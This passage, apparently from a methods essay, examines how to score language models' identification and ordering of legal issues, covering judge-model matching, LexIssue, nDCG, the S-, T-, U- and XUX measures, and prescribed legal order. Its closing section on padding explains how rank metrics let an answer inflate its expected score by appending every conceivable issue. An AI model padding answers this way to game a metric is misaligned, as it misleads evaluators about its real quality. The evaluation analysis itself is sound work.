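Lawyers can agree about the substance of a text and still divide it into different numbers of issues. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the legal issues from Italian tax judgments and compared its lists with those of two tax-law experts. The experts first agreed to define an issue as a legal question that the judge explicitly decides, that requires interpreting or applying a legal source, and that comes with enough argument to fill in a structured record. Before seeing the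 model's output, each expert wrote a list of issues, phrasing each as a "whether" clause, and then matched it to the model's list by content rather than wording.

On the 20 judgments that both experts read, one expert found 47 issues and the other found 37. All 37 had a counterpart on the longer list, which gives an F1 of 88.1%. The experts disagreed only about whether to include the other 10.

The model, DeepSeek V3, rarely invented an issue but often left one out. Measured against each expert's full set of 35 judgments, its precision was 94.4%, and its recall was 69.9% for one expert and 82.3% for the other. It left issues out partly because the prompt asked for the main issues, "typically one or two".

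That instruction suits an index of judgments, but it would distort a measurement of order. An extractor that kept only the main issues of the buried answer would return the breach and the cap. Without the minor issues ahead of it, the cap would move from fourth place to second, and its reciprocal rank would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. The same prompt included an instruction to list legal references in decreasing order of importance. Listing issues that way would put the cap first in every answer that mentioned it. A prompt for rank scoring should instruct the model to list every issue in the order it appears in the answer.

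High accuracy at extracting information doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell issues apart. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models write the reasoning and ruling of Chinese judgments, reports that its judge model extracted information correctly 99.41% of the time. The test used details that a person could check against the text, and the model had to copy each one without rephrasing. Copying a detail is much easier than deciding whether two paragraphs about a contract raise one issue or two.

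Extraction can also vary from run to run. Piccioli and colleagues' model gave different results for identical inputs, even with its randomness setting at zero. An evaluator should therefore save the extracted list and calculate every metric from it.

### Why shared wording is a poor guide

Counting the words two issues share is the way to match them that takes the least computation. ROUGE-1, a common measure of this kind, can be calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

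| Issue in the answer | Same issue? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the notification period expired? | Yes | 0.15 |
| Did the buyer cause the defect? | No | 0.71 |

The correct match shares only the word "the" with the reference. The wrong one shares five words with it, but raises a different defense.

Overlap also favors answers that quote a lot. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether a judge model has found the error in a text. One gives credit when the judge's comments overlap with the faulty passage, and the other has a small language model decide whether the comments identify it. The two methods agreed on 94% of passages in one condition but only 70% in another. In the second condition, the judge quoted heavily, so it could earn credit for overlap without locating the error. A legal answer that copied out the facts at length could benefit the same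 way.

### LexIssue

Xie and colleagues ran the most detailed test of matching for legal issues. They sampled 450 Chinese civil cases, using 20 to develop their method and 430 for the benchmark. Experts identified 1,303 disputed issues in the benchmark cases, or 3.03 per case. About 80% were questions of law and 11% questions of fact, and the rest were mixed or procedural. The models being tested have to identify the disputed issues from the claim and the defense, without the judgment. GPT-4o reconstructed the claim and the defense from the court's account of them.

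A judge model, Qwen-3.5-27B, pairs each issue in the answer with the most similar issue on the reference list. It then scores the pair from 0 to 10 for whether the two are the same issue. A pair counts as a match if its score exceeds a threshold. If several issues in the answer are paired with the same reference issue, only the highest-scoring pair can count.

The second stage follows a rubric that legal experts wrote. The judge checks whether both issues are substantive or both procedural, whether both concern law or both concern fact, and whether they play the same role in the claim. Each kind of mismatch limits the score. In the prompt's example, the reference issue is whether the claimant was working for the defendants as an unpaid helper. The candidate issue is whether the accident happened while the claimant was hauling sand as a helper or gathering reeds. Both mention a helper, but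 the candidate concerns only background facts, so it scores 2 out of 10.

Xie and colleagues compared this judge with two methods that need less computation, using 230 issues that experts had annotated. The second method uses embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are.

| Method | Finding the closest reference issue | Deciding whether it is the same issue | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
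|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.965 | 0.852 | 0.668 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.870 | 0.635 | 0.178 |
| Embeddings | 0.870 | 0.665 | 0.254 |

All three methods usually find the closest candidate. The methods that take little compute fail at deciding whether it is close enough to count as a match, which matters most when an answer contains issues that aren't on the list.

Even the judge model gets about one decision in seven wrong. If its errors were independent, a case with three decisions would contain at least one error 38% of the time. Human experts also disagree sometimes. Two who separately annotated the same 40 cases had a kappa of 0.687.

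The table gives the average F1 of four of the eight models, with and without access to a database of issues that commonly arise in each type of dispute.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with the database |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.701 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.583 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.542 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.538 | 0.594 |

The database helped all eight models, while a longer prompt with definitions and legal reasoning instructions lowered all eight scores. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores are more useful for understanding the benchmark than for judging what AI can do now. They also depend on the matching rules. On civil cases in Hu and colleagues' benchmark, models scored between 0.62 and 0.83 for identifying disputed issues, but they were given the court's findings of fact, and the scoring gives some credit for partial matches.

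The LexIssue score does not account for order, but its matching procedure could support a rank score if the evaluator recorded the position of each issue in the model's answer and experts graded the 1,303 reference issues for importance.

### When the answer and the list divide the case differently

Suppose an answer lists all four issues of the machine case in the ideal order, but splits the cap into three questions: whether clause 14 is part of the contract, whether it covers this kind of loss, and whether a statute makes it void. Another answer combines the cap and the breach in one item, asking how much the buyer can recover for the breach given clause 14. Neither is a mistake in legal analysis, but the scores depend heavily on how the evaluator matches these items to the four issues.

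| How the evaluator treats the answer | nDCG |
|---|---|
| Cap in three items, each earning 3 points | 1.54 |
| Cap in three items, only the first earning points | 0.89 |
| The three items merged into one | 1.00 |
| Cap and breach in one item, which earns points for both | 1.18 |
| Cap and breach in one item, which earns points for the cap only | 0.80 |
| Cap and breach in one item, which earns points for the breach only | 0.60 |
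| The combined item divided into two | 1.00 |

A score above 1 means the evaluator has credited an issue more than once or put two issues in the same place. Requiring one-to-one matches prevents this, but the two extra items about the cap stay in second and third place and push the breach down to fourth. The evaluator should merge items that match the same reference issue and put the merged item where the first one appeared. A partner may still have to read three paragraphs about the cap before reaching the breach. The evaluator can account for this by measuring position in words instead of counting the cap three times.

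A combined item needs the opposite treatment, which Xie and colleagues' method doesn't provide. They instruct the judge to score an item by its primary issue, treat any other issue in it as noise, and deduct half a point for each extra element, or a full point if the extra element creates a contradiction. The judge chooses the primary issue by ranking the elements of a claim first, then its legal effects, then defenses. Under this rule, the combined item would probably count as the breach, and the answer would lose credit for the cap and score 0.60. Ranking by legal category can conflict with what matters most to the client.

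Differences in how people divide a text into issues can also look like omissions. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), research assistants found 133 issues in recordings of council meetings and a model found 131. One-to-one matching paired 102 issues from each list, so the model's recall was 76.7% and its precision was 77.9%. Many of the unpaired issues came from public comment periods, which the assistants and the model had divided differently.

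Merging can also join separate issues, because loosely related items can form a chain. An item about the breach resembles one about recovering losses, which resembles one about the cap. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) addresses this problem in the points that reviewers raise about a paper. A model labels pairs of points as the same, as one being more specific than the other, or as partly related. Within a review, only points labelled the same are merged. Between reviewers, looser matches also count, but a model then checks each group that links more than two points and splits it if the points don't all raise one issue. A legal evaluator could make the same check before merging items that might be separate issues.

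Unless items about the same issue are merged, it is easy to confuse the share of items that match with the share of issues found. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) notes that in reviews of scientific papers, several items can match one reference issue and leave others undiscovered. If an answer contains three items about the cap and one about the breach, all four match, but they cover only half of the issues on the reference list.

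Some items could match more than one reference issue. Suppose the first item in an answer is whether the buyer can recover its full loss, and the second is whether clause 14 limits damages. If the reference issues are the breach and the cap on damages, the first item could match either, but the second can match only the cap. Xie and colleagues' method picks one reference issue for each item before it compares items with each other. If it picks the cap for both, the breach goes unmatched. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that look for security flaws, lets the judge propose several matches for each finding. An algorithm then chooses the largest set of pairs in which no finding or reference entry appears twice. Here it would match the first item to the breach and the second to the cap.

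The largest set of matches is enough to calculate F1, but a rank score can also depend on which item is matched to which issue. If both items could match either issue, both assignments produce two matches. But if the answer contains only these items, its nDCG is 0.82 when the first is matched to the cap and 0.75 when it is matched to the breach. The evaluator therefore needs a further rule, such as preferring the assignment in which the judge has more confidence.

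### Issue trees

Another solution is to decide in advance which questions belong together. In one of Lee and colleagues' issue trees, the question of whether a death counts as an insured accident is placed above narrower questions, such as whether the event was sudden and whether it had an external cause. If an answer raised only the narrower questions, a program could use the tree to combine them into one item.

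Lee and colleagues instead give every issue in the tree equal coverage points, so a topic split into many issues is worth more than one left whole. For a rank score, the evaluator should assign the gain to the broader issue and use the narrower ones only to recognize it in an answer.

Their judge also works in the opposite direction from Xie and colleagues' judge, looking for each reference issue in the answer, so nobody has to split the answer first. This avoids false splits, but it doesn't locate the issues or count the irrelevant ones. To get positions, the evaluator would have to ask the judge to quote the passage where each issue first appears, and this would give the order of the relevant issues only.

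The trees make human grading fairly consistent. Two groups of Korean lawyers graded answers to 44 cases, and the agreement between their scores was 0.87 by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74 for strong judge models, but only 0.20 for one small model. Judge models also agreed with each other more when they graded issue by issue than when they gave the whole answer one mark out of ten. These figures are for total scores, in which errors on two issues can cancel out. In a rank score, they cancel out only if the issues have similar gains and positions.

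### How matching errors change the scores

The next table shows how single errors affect the scores of two answers that contain all four issues. One lists the issues in the ideal order, and the other, the buried answer, lists them in the order misrepresentation, late notice, breach, cap. If the judge misses a match, the issue keeps its place but scores zero.

| Answer and error | F1 | nDCG | RR, cap only |
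|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal order, no error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ideal order, first issue missed | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Ideal order, fourth issue missed | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Buried, no error | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Buried, first issue missed | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Buried, fourth issue missed | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Buried, first issue split in two | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Buried, first issue mistaken for the cap | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

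In the ideal order, missing the first match lowers nDCG by 0.58 and missing the fourth lowers it by 0.08. The difference is sevenfold because the cap has three times the gain of late notice, and first place carries 2.3 times the weight of fourth. F1 falls by the same amount either way. In the buried answer, the lower weight of fourth place partly offsets the cap's larger gain, so missing the cap there lowers nDCG only slightly more than missing misrepresentation in first place.

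A false split does the most harm near the top of an answer, because it pushes every later issue down. Splitting misrepresentation in two, for example, moves late notice, the breach and the cap down one place each. Splitting the last issue doesn't affect nDCG.

The last row of the table is the most misleading. Suppose the answer's point about misrepresentation mentions that the contract excludes liability for false statements, and the judge mistakes this for the liability cap. The answer's real point about the cap, in fourth place, then has no issue left to match. F1 falls to 0.75, as it should after a matching error, but nDCG rises to 0.89 and the buried answer scores higher than the focused one.

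Errors of this kind are common. In Lee and colleagues' error analysis, the judge model was too generous compared with the lawyers because it accepted similar but different legal concepts as equivalent. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) reports a comparable pattern outside law. Model-made links between documents and nuggets in a TREC collection had a precision of about 69% and a recall of about 90% against human judgments. At those rates, the model would find 90 of every 100 true links, miss 10 and add about 40 false ones.

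Random misses are less worrying in a large benchmark. If a judge misses each true match with a probability of 10%, every answer's expected nDCG and expected reciprocal rank for the cap fall by 10%. The models stay in the same order on average, but scores for individual cases become noisier. For an answer in the ideal order, the standard deviation from such misses is 0.15 for recall, 0.19 for nDCG and 0.30 for the cap's reciprocal rank, which depends on a single match. Averaging over 430 similar cases reduces even the last figure to about 0.014.

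Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If one model habitually writes "exclusion clause" where the reference list has "liability cap", the judge may miss the match in case after case. An evaluator with limited time to check matches by hand should start with the decisive issue in each case and whatever the judge matched to it, then check the first item of each answer.

### Asking for a position or calculating it

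Studies of medical diagnosis often skip the intermediate steps and ask a judge model where the correct diagnosis ranks. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that lists the ten most likely diagnoses for a set of symptoms. The judge received the list and the correct diagnosis, and had to return its rank as a single whole number, or a code if it was absent. The system put the correct diagnosis first in 46.1% of cases and in the top five in 75.6%.

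Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, did much the same with lists of five possible eye conditions. Two judge models graded 1,500 answers and gave the same rank 95.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.823. They agreed only 62.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.365, on whether the answer included the other diagnoses a doctor should consider.

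The agreement on rank is less impressive than it looks, because the judges seldom had to search past the first diagnosis. The main judge found the correct diagnosis in first place in 88% of the answers, and the prompt automatically assigns rank 1 in that case. Both judges were also language models, so their agreement doesn't show that doctors would have given the same ranks. The task was easy too, since each answer had a fixed format and each case had one correct diagnosis with a recognized name. Judging completeness is closer to grading a legal answer, because the judge has to find several expected items, some of which may be worded differently in the answer.

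If the judge returns only a single number for a legal answer, an evaluator also can't tell where an error came from. If the judge returns 3 for the cap in the buried answer, it may have overlooked an issue, merged two, or miscounted. Hu and colleagues instead have their judge label every pair of issues as equivalent, partially equivalent or not equivalent, and then use ordinary code to compute a score from the labels. On 50 pairs of issues, the judge's labels agreed with the majority view of three legal professionals with a kappa of 0.82. An evaluator who saves such labels, along with each issue's position, can trace a suspicious score to the pair that caused it, and can recompute scores with other gains, discounts or cut-offs without calling the judge again.

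Partial matches need their own rule because they affect the score more near the top of an answer. If a vague first item, such as "check the contract terms", earns half credit for the cap, an otherwise perfect answer scores 0.71. Labeling every pair also takes more work than Xie and colleagues' two stages. Comparing the padded answer's 12 items with four reference issues takes 48 decisions, while the two stages need at most 24.

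An evaluator can still reasonably ask the judge for the position when the answer is a numbered list and only the decisive issue counts. The judge can return the number of the matching item and quote its text. A few lines of code can then check that the quotation comes from that item and calculate the reciprocal rank.

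## Scoring order when the answer is prose

Rank metrics need a list, so the evaluator reduces each answer to a sequence of issues before scoring it. That sequence leaves out some of the information a memo gives about priority. The 900-word memo below, on the machine case, discusses the issues in the same order as the buried answer but opens with a short paragraph on the most important one.

| Words | Content |
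|---|---|
| 1–60 | Opening: the liability cap will probably decide whether the claim is worth bringing |
| 61–160 | Misrepresentation |
| 161–300 | Late notice |
| 301–600 | Breach of the quality term |
| 601–900 | Liability cap |

### What a list leaves out

The memo gets an nDCG of 0.96 if the extractor lists issues in order of first appearance, because the cap then comes first. If the extractor skips the opening and lists the four main discussions, the cap comes last and the memo gets 0.76, the same score as the buried answer.

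The memo raises the cap early but doesn't explain how it works until the last third. The cap therefore has two positions, and a list can record only one. The first list doesn't show that the reader has to wait for the explanation, and the second leaves out the paragraph that a hurried partner would find most useful.

A list also gives every issue one entry, although this memo has 360 words on the cap and 100 on misrepresentation. Length is weak evidence of priority. Lawyers tend to use limited space for what matters, but a cap that plainly applies may need only two lines, while a difficult side issue needs a page.

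The list also omits explicit statements of priority. An answer produces the same list whether its first line calls the cap decisive or mentions it in passing. Headings don't change the list either, although they let a partner skip the 540 words between the opening and the cap.

### The S-measure

The One Click Access task took a more direct approach by scoring where information appeared in the text itself. It was part of NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluation workshops for search and related technologies. Each system received a query, such as the name of a celebrity or a hospital, and returned one short text instead of a page of links (Sakai, Kato and Song, *Overview of NTCIR-9 1CLICK*, 2011). The text had to put important information first and keep the user's reading to a minimum.

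Five people gave each nugget a weight from 1 to 3, and the organizers added up the weights. Two assessors then read each text independently and marked the nuggets they found, while the software recorded the positions. This took an average of 151 seconds per text. The resulting score, the S-measure, is

S = sum of w × max(0, L − offset) for the nuggets found / sum of w × max(0, L − offset*) for all nuggets

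Here w is the nugget's weight, offset is the number of characters from the start of the text to the end of the nugget, and L is the reader's patience in characters. The formula assumes a constant reading speed, so a nugget's value falls linearly and reaches zero after L characters. In the denominator, offset* is the nugget's position in a hypothetical ideal text that states every nugget as briefly as possible, from heaviest to lightest, with the shorter of two equally heavy nuggets first. If L is very large, position stops mattering and S becomes the share of total weight that the answer covers, as in a coverage rubric.

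For legal answers it is easier to count words. Suppose L is 1,200 words, or five minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. An issue stated by word 60 keeps 1 − 60/1,200 = 0.95 of its value. An issue stated by word 900 keeps 0.25, and one stated after word 1,200 keeps none.

The next table applies this to the focused, buried and padded answers. It assumes that each issue takes at least 30 words to state, so the ideal text is 120 words long. In one column each issue takes 30 words, and in the other it takes 200.

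| Answer | S, 30 words per issue | S, 200 words per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Buried | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Padded | 1.00 | 0.70 |

If the issues are short, a partner reaches the cap in the buried answer within half a minute, so the cap's late position matters little. If each issue takes 200 words, the partner needs more than three minutes, and the focused answer scores higher. A rank metric gives the same score in both cases. The second column also shows a drawback of the ideal text, which contains only 120 words of bare statements. Even a well-ordered memo scores only 0.70 because its 800 words of analysis are compared with that short text.

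One system in the task had good coverage but poor ordering. On queries that asked for a definition, it came third on weighted recall and eighth out of ten on S. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because the weighted recall ranking included nuggets that either assessor had found, while the S ranking included only those that both had found.

### First mention, longest passage or end of passage

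In the One Click task, a nugget's position is the end of the text that conveys it, because the user "has to read THROUGH the nugget", as Sakai, Kato and Song write. Their overview illustrates this with a query asking where in Japan, apart from Ueno Zoo, a person can see a panda. If a system answers with the Japanese for "Hyogo's Oji Zoo, Wakayama's Adventure World", the name Hyogo ends at the second character, but the reader doesn't learn that Oji Zoo is in Hyogo until the eighth, so that nugget's position would be 8.

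Facts like these only need to be stated, but a legal issue can take 30 words to state and 300 to analyze, so the evaluator has to choose which of several positions in the text to use for it. The table scores the 900-word memo under three rules, with L = 1,200.

| Rule | Cap | Breach | Misrepresentation | Late notice | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first full statement | 60 | 330 | 90 | 190 | 0.91 |
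| Start of the longest passage | 600 | 300 | 60 | 160 | 0.72 |
| End of the last passage | 900 | 600 | 160 | 300 | 0.51 |

The first rule suits a test of issue spotting, where the task is to name the issues. It needs a strict definition of what counts as stating an issue, or a reference to clause 14 in the summary of the facts would count as spotting the cap. Nagl points out a related problem for judge models that must quote the text that earns credit, which is that a candidate may state a rule only to reject it. An early sentence dismissing the cap as irrelevant should therefore not count as putting the decisive issue first.

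Placing each issue by its longest passage avoids credit for passing mentions, but it ignores the opening summary. The result also depends on how the grader divides the text. If a paragraph on late notice interrupts the discussion of the cap, the longer part of that discussion determines the cap's position.

The third rule measures how long the reader waits for a resolution, which may be what matters to a client. But it penalizes thorough analysis. If the writer doubled the discussion of the cap to 600 words, the discussion would end at word 1,200 and the decisive issue would score zero.

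Evaluators also need a rule for when assessors disagree about position. In the first One Click task, if both assessors found a nugget, the organizers averaged the two positions. In the second, described by Kato, Sakai and colleagues in *Report from the NTCIR-10 1CLICK-2 Japanese Subtask* (2013), they took the smaller one. The difference is probably slight in a text of 500 characters. In the memo, however, one assessor might mark the cap at word 60 and another at word 900. The average, word 480, falls in the middle of the discussion of breach and matches neither assessor's reading. It gives the cap 0.60 of its value. It would be better to record separately where the answer first states an issue and where it resolves it, and publish a score for each.

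### How patient a reader?

The result also depends on L. Sakai, Kato and Song first set it to 1,000 characters, about two minutes of reading in Japanese, in *Click the search button and be happy* (2011), and the One Click task reduced it to 500. Sakai and Kato rescored the task's ten sets of system outputs with other values of L in *One Click One Revisited* (2012). The table compares each new ranking with the official one, using the nuggets that both assessors found. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so the number of pairs that changed order can be calculated from Kendall's tau.

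| L in characters | Reading time | Tau with the official ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (weighted recall) | – | 0.87 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 0.96 | 1 |
| 250 | 30 seconds | 0.78 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 seconds | 0.64 | 8 |

Some of the reversals involved systems from Kyoto University and Microsoft. Kyoto's system covered more of the important information, while Microsoft's put the most important items nearer the beginning. For a query about a holiday resort, the Kyoto text contained four nuggets, ending at characters 81, 232, 312 and 326. The Microsoft text contained three, all within the first 48 characters. With L = 500, the Microsoft text scored 0.332 against Kyoto's 0.200. With L = 250, the gap widened to 0.528 against 0.120, because a reader with 30 seconds doesn't reach the last two nuggets in the Kyoto text.

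Sakai and Kato recommend reporting both values. With L = 250, there were statistically significant differences between more pairs of systems than with the other settings. L = 50 did poorly because it ignores most of each text.

The machine case is just as sensitive. If each issue takes 200 words and L is at least 800, the unnormalized score is 5 − 1,400/L for the focused answer and 7 − 4,200/L for the buried one. The scores are equal at L = 1,400, so a partner with five minutes to read should prefer the focused answer, while one with six minutes should prefer the buried one. If a benchmark publishes scores for only one value of L, its designers have decided for readers which answer ranks higher.

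### What the T-measure adds

The S-measure ignores irrelevant text that comes after the last relevant nugget. Sakai and Kato therefore added the T-measure, where T stands for terseness:

T = total length of the shortest wordings of the nuggets found / length of the whole text

One query asked for the three duties of a Japanese citizen. Microsoft's system answered in 15 characters and Kyoto's in 441. Both texts contained all three duties near the beginning, so their S scores were 0.988 and 0.977. Their T scores were 0.400 and 0.014.

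A combined score, S#, works like F1 but lets the evaluator decide how much more S should count than T:

S# = (1 + β²) × T × S / (β² × T + S)

Sakai and Kato recommend β = 10. T alone distinguishes poorly between systems. With β = 10, S# detects about as many significant differences as S. In the example, S# is 0.97 for Microsoft's text and 0.57 for Kyoto's.

The second One Click task used S# as its main metric. Kato, Sakai and colleagues hired four people to write answers, and three of the four scored far above every automatic system. This is some evidence that S# gives good texts high scores. The human-written answers were also easier to read, which S# does not measure.

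T is harder to justify for legal analysis. With 200 words per issue, the focused and buried answers both have a T of 0.15 (120/800 or 60/400), although they contain nothing irrelevant. The padded answer has a T of 0.05. Most of the words that lower T in the first two answers are reasoning, and cutting them to raise the score would make the advice worse. An evaluator could instead divide the number of words on relevant issues by the length of the answer, which would give the focused and buried answers 1 and the padded answer 0.33.

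### Following the reader's path

The S-measure assumes that everyone starts at the first word and reads straight through. Sakai and Dou, in *Summaries, ranked retrieval and sessions* (2013), removed this assumption with the U-measure. Sakai, in *How Intuitive Are Diversified Search Metrics?* (2013), explains how it works. The evaluator first joins together everything the user read, in the order they read it, to make a "trailtext". The score is the sum of the gains in the trailtext, each reduced in a straight line according to its position there:

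U = sum of gain × max(0, 1 − position / L)

In the memo, a partner might read the opening, follow a heading to the cap, and then go back for the other three issues. The partner then finishes the discussion of the cap after reading 360 words instead of 900, so the cap keeps 0.70 of its value instead of 0.25. The total is 3.72, compared with 3.37 for someone who reads straight through. The headings cause this difference, which no list-based metric could measure.

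The trailtext ideally comes from records of what people looked at or clicked on. Without such records, the evaluator has to assume a reading path. For web search, Sakai assumed that users read a 200-character extract for each result and 20% of every relevant page, and set L to 132,000 characters based on about 21.8 million Bing sessions. No comparable figure exists for legal memos, although a firm whose document software records scrolling could produce one.

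Another metric, time-biased gain, discounts by time spent instead of text read. Sakai notes that the two are basically equivalent if reading speed is constant. It may not be constant in a memo, where a paragraph interpreting clause 14 takes longer to read than a paragraph of facts.

In *Two-layered Summaries for Mobile Search*, Kato, Pavlu and colleagues (2016) compared a version of the U-measure with people's preferences. Each summary had a first layer of general information with links and a second layer that opened when the user tapped one. They hired about 14 crowd workers for each of 25 queries in English and 25 in Japanese. The workers compared summaries from seven systems in pairs, considering how much useful information each one gave and how quickly they could get it.

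The metric agreed with the majority of workers on up to 74.2% of pairs in English and 70.6% in Japanese. In both languages, agreement was highest when L was well above its default. The best setting in English was 24,000 characters, at which information 1,000 characters into the text keeps 96% of its value. So a very slight discount for position predicted the workers' choices better than a steep one, even though the instructions mentioned speed.

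Kato, Pavlu and colleagues suggest that paid workers may be more patient than people who are actually searching. The same could be true of lawyers paid to compare answers. Still, the result is a reason to start with a large L and reduce it only if evidence from real readers supports a steeper discount.

### Reading models for generated text

This problem has become more common because search engines now often use language models to answer in paragraphs. Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, propose a reading model for such answers. They found no studies of how people read them, so they drew on research about reading documents in general and assumed that people read statements in order, pay less attention as they go, and stop when they have what they need. Under these assumptions, a statement gets less weight the later it appears. An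 answer therefore scores higher if it follows the "inverted pyramid" of news articles, with the most important facts first and the details later.

This gives a reason to discount later statements in prose, but it doesn't provide a discount curve. Gienapp and colleagues think DCG could be applied to statements, but they are unsure whether its logarithmic discount describes how readers' attention fades.

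They also leave out skipping, reasoning that irrelevant statements add no gain anyway. That is true of the skipped statement itself, but skipping it also lets the reader reach later statements sooner. A partner who skips the 240 words on misrepresentation and late notice reaches the breach a minute sooner, but a model without skipping discounts the breach as if the partner had read all 240.

Sakai, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries*, point out that the S-measure already had a falling weight of this kind in 2011. Their own proposal deals with text that has an overview followed by sections with headings. It treats the overview, each heading and each statement as one line, and assumes that readers are equally likely to stop after any line. If X(l) is the average score of the first l lines, the expected user experience (XUX) of a text with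 n lines is

XUX = (X(1) + X(2) + … + X(n)) / n

The overview's score depends on whether it answers the user's question, represents the sections below it, and is supported by the cited documents. Headings are scored on whether they match the text that follows them, and statements on whether they are relevant and well supported.

Each line counts in its own average and in the average for every later line, so the early lines account for most of the score. Suppose a memo has an overview and four sections, each with a heading and a single statement, and each line can earn one point. The overview accounts for 31% of the maximum score, the statement in the first section for 15%, and the statement in the last section for 1%. The ratio between the two statements is about twelve to one before rounding. With DCG's logarithm, the first of four issues counts only 2.3 times as much as the fourth.

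XUX is the only one of these metrics that treats the opening summary separately, and the memo would score higher under it for naming the cap there. But Sakai, Lee and colleagues published XUX before testing it. They plan to ask people to choose between pairs of summaries, fit the weights of its components to some of the choices, and check the scores against the rest. They will also remove the headings or the first section from some summaries to see how the score changes. Until they have results, the twelve-to-one ratio rests only on the formula, without evidence from readers.

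### When the law prescribes the order

All these metrics treat an early position as a sign of importance. But in much legal writing, the structure of the law determines the order, so a writer who puts a minor issue first may be following that structure.

A US federal court must establish its jurisdiction before it rules on the merits, even if nobody disputes it. German lawyers likewise examine whether an action is admissible before they ask whether it is well founded. In civil cases, they usually take contract claims before tort claims, and for each claim ask whether it arose, whether it has lapsed and whether the claimant can still enforce it. The limitation period belongs to the last step. An adviser who wants to know whether a client can still sue may well check it first, so the same issue can properly come at the beginning of one document and near the end of another.

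The appraisal style of German exams also fixes the order within each step. As Nagl describes it, the student states the question, defines the legal requirements, applies them to the facts and only then reaches a result. A metric that rewards early conclusions would penalize students for using the style the exam tests.

A careful lawyer could defend the order of issues in the buried answer, even though no other order of the four gets a lower nDCG. Misrepresentation comes first because it may undo the contract. Late notice comes next because the buyer may have lost its rights. The breach then establishes liability, and the cap limits the damages.

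This objection is strongest for exam opinions and draft judgments and weaker for memos, where Garner and Kotter want the answer first, whatever order the analysis follows. The two kinds of order also often match, because a missed deadline or a lack of jurisdiction can end the case.

They conflict most often when a threshold issue exists but poses no problem. The writer can then deal with it in a sentence such as "Nobody disputes that the court has jurisdiction." If the reference list includes jurisdiction as a minor issue, that sentence takes first place and the cap drops to second, where DCG's discount reduces its gain to 63% of the full value. Under the S-measure with L = 1,200, a sentence of about ten words reduces the cap's value by less than 1%. Measuring position in words therefore removes much of the problem for short preliminaries, but not for a threshold issue that needs a page.

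An evaluator could also accept the prescribed order as ideal, alongside the order of importance. The buried answer would then get full marks. But so would any answer that reached the same order by accident, and the evaluator could no longer tell from the score whether the writer knew that the cap was decisive.

### Separating priority from position

Gienapp and colleagues treat a text's logical structure as a quality of the whole response, separate from the value of each statement. Similarly, legal evaluators can let the analysis follow whatever order the law requires and look elsewhere for the writer's priorities.

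One option is to score only the opening summary. The memo's summary names only the cap, so success at rank 1 is 1, whatever order the body follows. A summary has room for only one or two issues, so the evaluator has to score it at a short cut-off and measure recall on the body. An answer in pure appraisal style has no summary to score. A good summary can also precede a poor analysis, although the representativeness test in XUX would catch a summary that doesn't match the sections below it.

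The study of two-layered summaries gives a further reason for caution. When Kato, Pavlu and colleagues scored only the first layer, agreement with the workers fell sharply, but scoring only the second layer worked nearly as well as scoring both. They note in their slides that they had asked the workers to look at the second layer, which may explain part of the result. The result still suggests that people who read past the opening judge a text largely by what comes after it.

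Alternatively, the evaluator can ask for a separate ranked list after the memo. Each issue then has a clear position, so the metrics for lists apply without a rule for locating issues in prose. However, the request prompts the model to set priorities it might not have set unasked, and a client who receives only the memo doesn't benefit from the list. The method also can't score existing memos or exam scripts. A model may put the cap first in its list but call misrepresentation the main problem in its memo, so the evaluator should check that the two agree.

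The remaining option is to grade the answer's explicit statements about priority. A judge model quotes any sentences that call an issue decisive, urgent or secondary. Nagl's design for exam rubrics allows for this kind of grading. An examiner may reserve up to a tenth of the points for how well the answer weights its issues, and must give a written reason for awarding them.

Such statements rarely give a complete order. The memo singles out the cap and leaves the other three issues unranked. Averaging nDCG over every order consistent with that gives 0.98. Without its opening paragraph, the same memo expresses no priority and gets 0.86, the average over all 24 orders. A memo that called late notice decisive would get 0.79. This narrow range makes nDCG a poor choice here. It would be clearer to record whether the answer identifies the decisive issue correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

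Grading stated priority also has weaknesses. A writer can call every issue critical, so the judge should give credit only if the answer ranks the cap above something else. Judges may also disagree about whether "a significant hurdle" means decisive. A sentence identifying the cap as decisive earns the same credit on the last page as on the first, although a partner with two minutes would see only the first page. The evaluator can correct for this by applying the word discount to the statement of priority but not to the order of the analysis. In the memo, that statement ends at word 60 and keeps 0.95 of its value.

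## Padding, list length and gaming

Rank metrics give an answer a higher score for putting the right issues first, but they don't lower the score for irrelevant issues added afterwards. The padded answer gets 1.00 on both nDCG and reciprocal rank despite its eight irrelevant issues, while the focused answer gets 0.82 on nDCG.

An irrelevant issue lowers nDCG only if it comes before a relevant one. If one of the eight moved to the top of the padded answer, every relevant issue would drop one place and nDCG would fall to 0.71. A guess at the end of the list can't lower the score and might raise it. If a minor issue has a 5% chance of being on the reference list, naming it in fifth place adds 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.02 points to the expected DCG, and naming a similar issue in fiftieth place still adds a little. The answer with the highest expected score therefore includes every issue that an expert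 might conceivably have listed.

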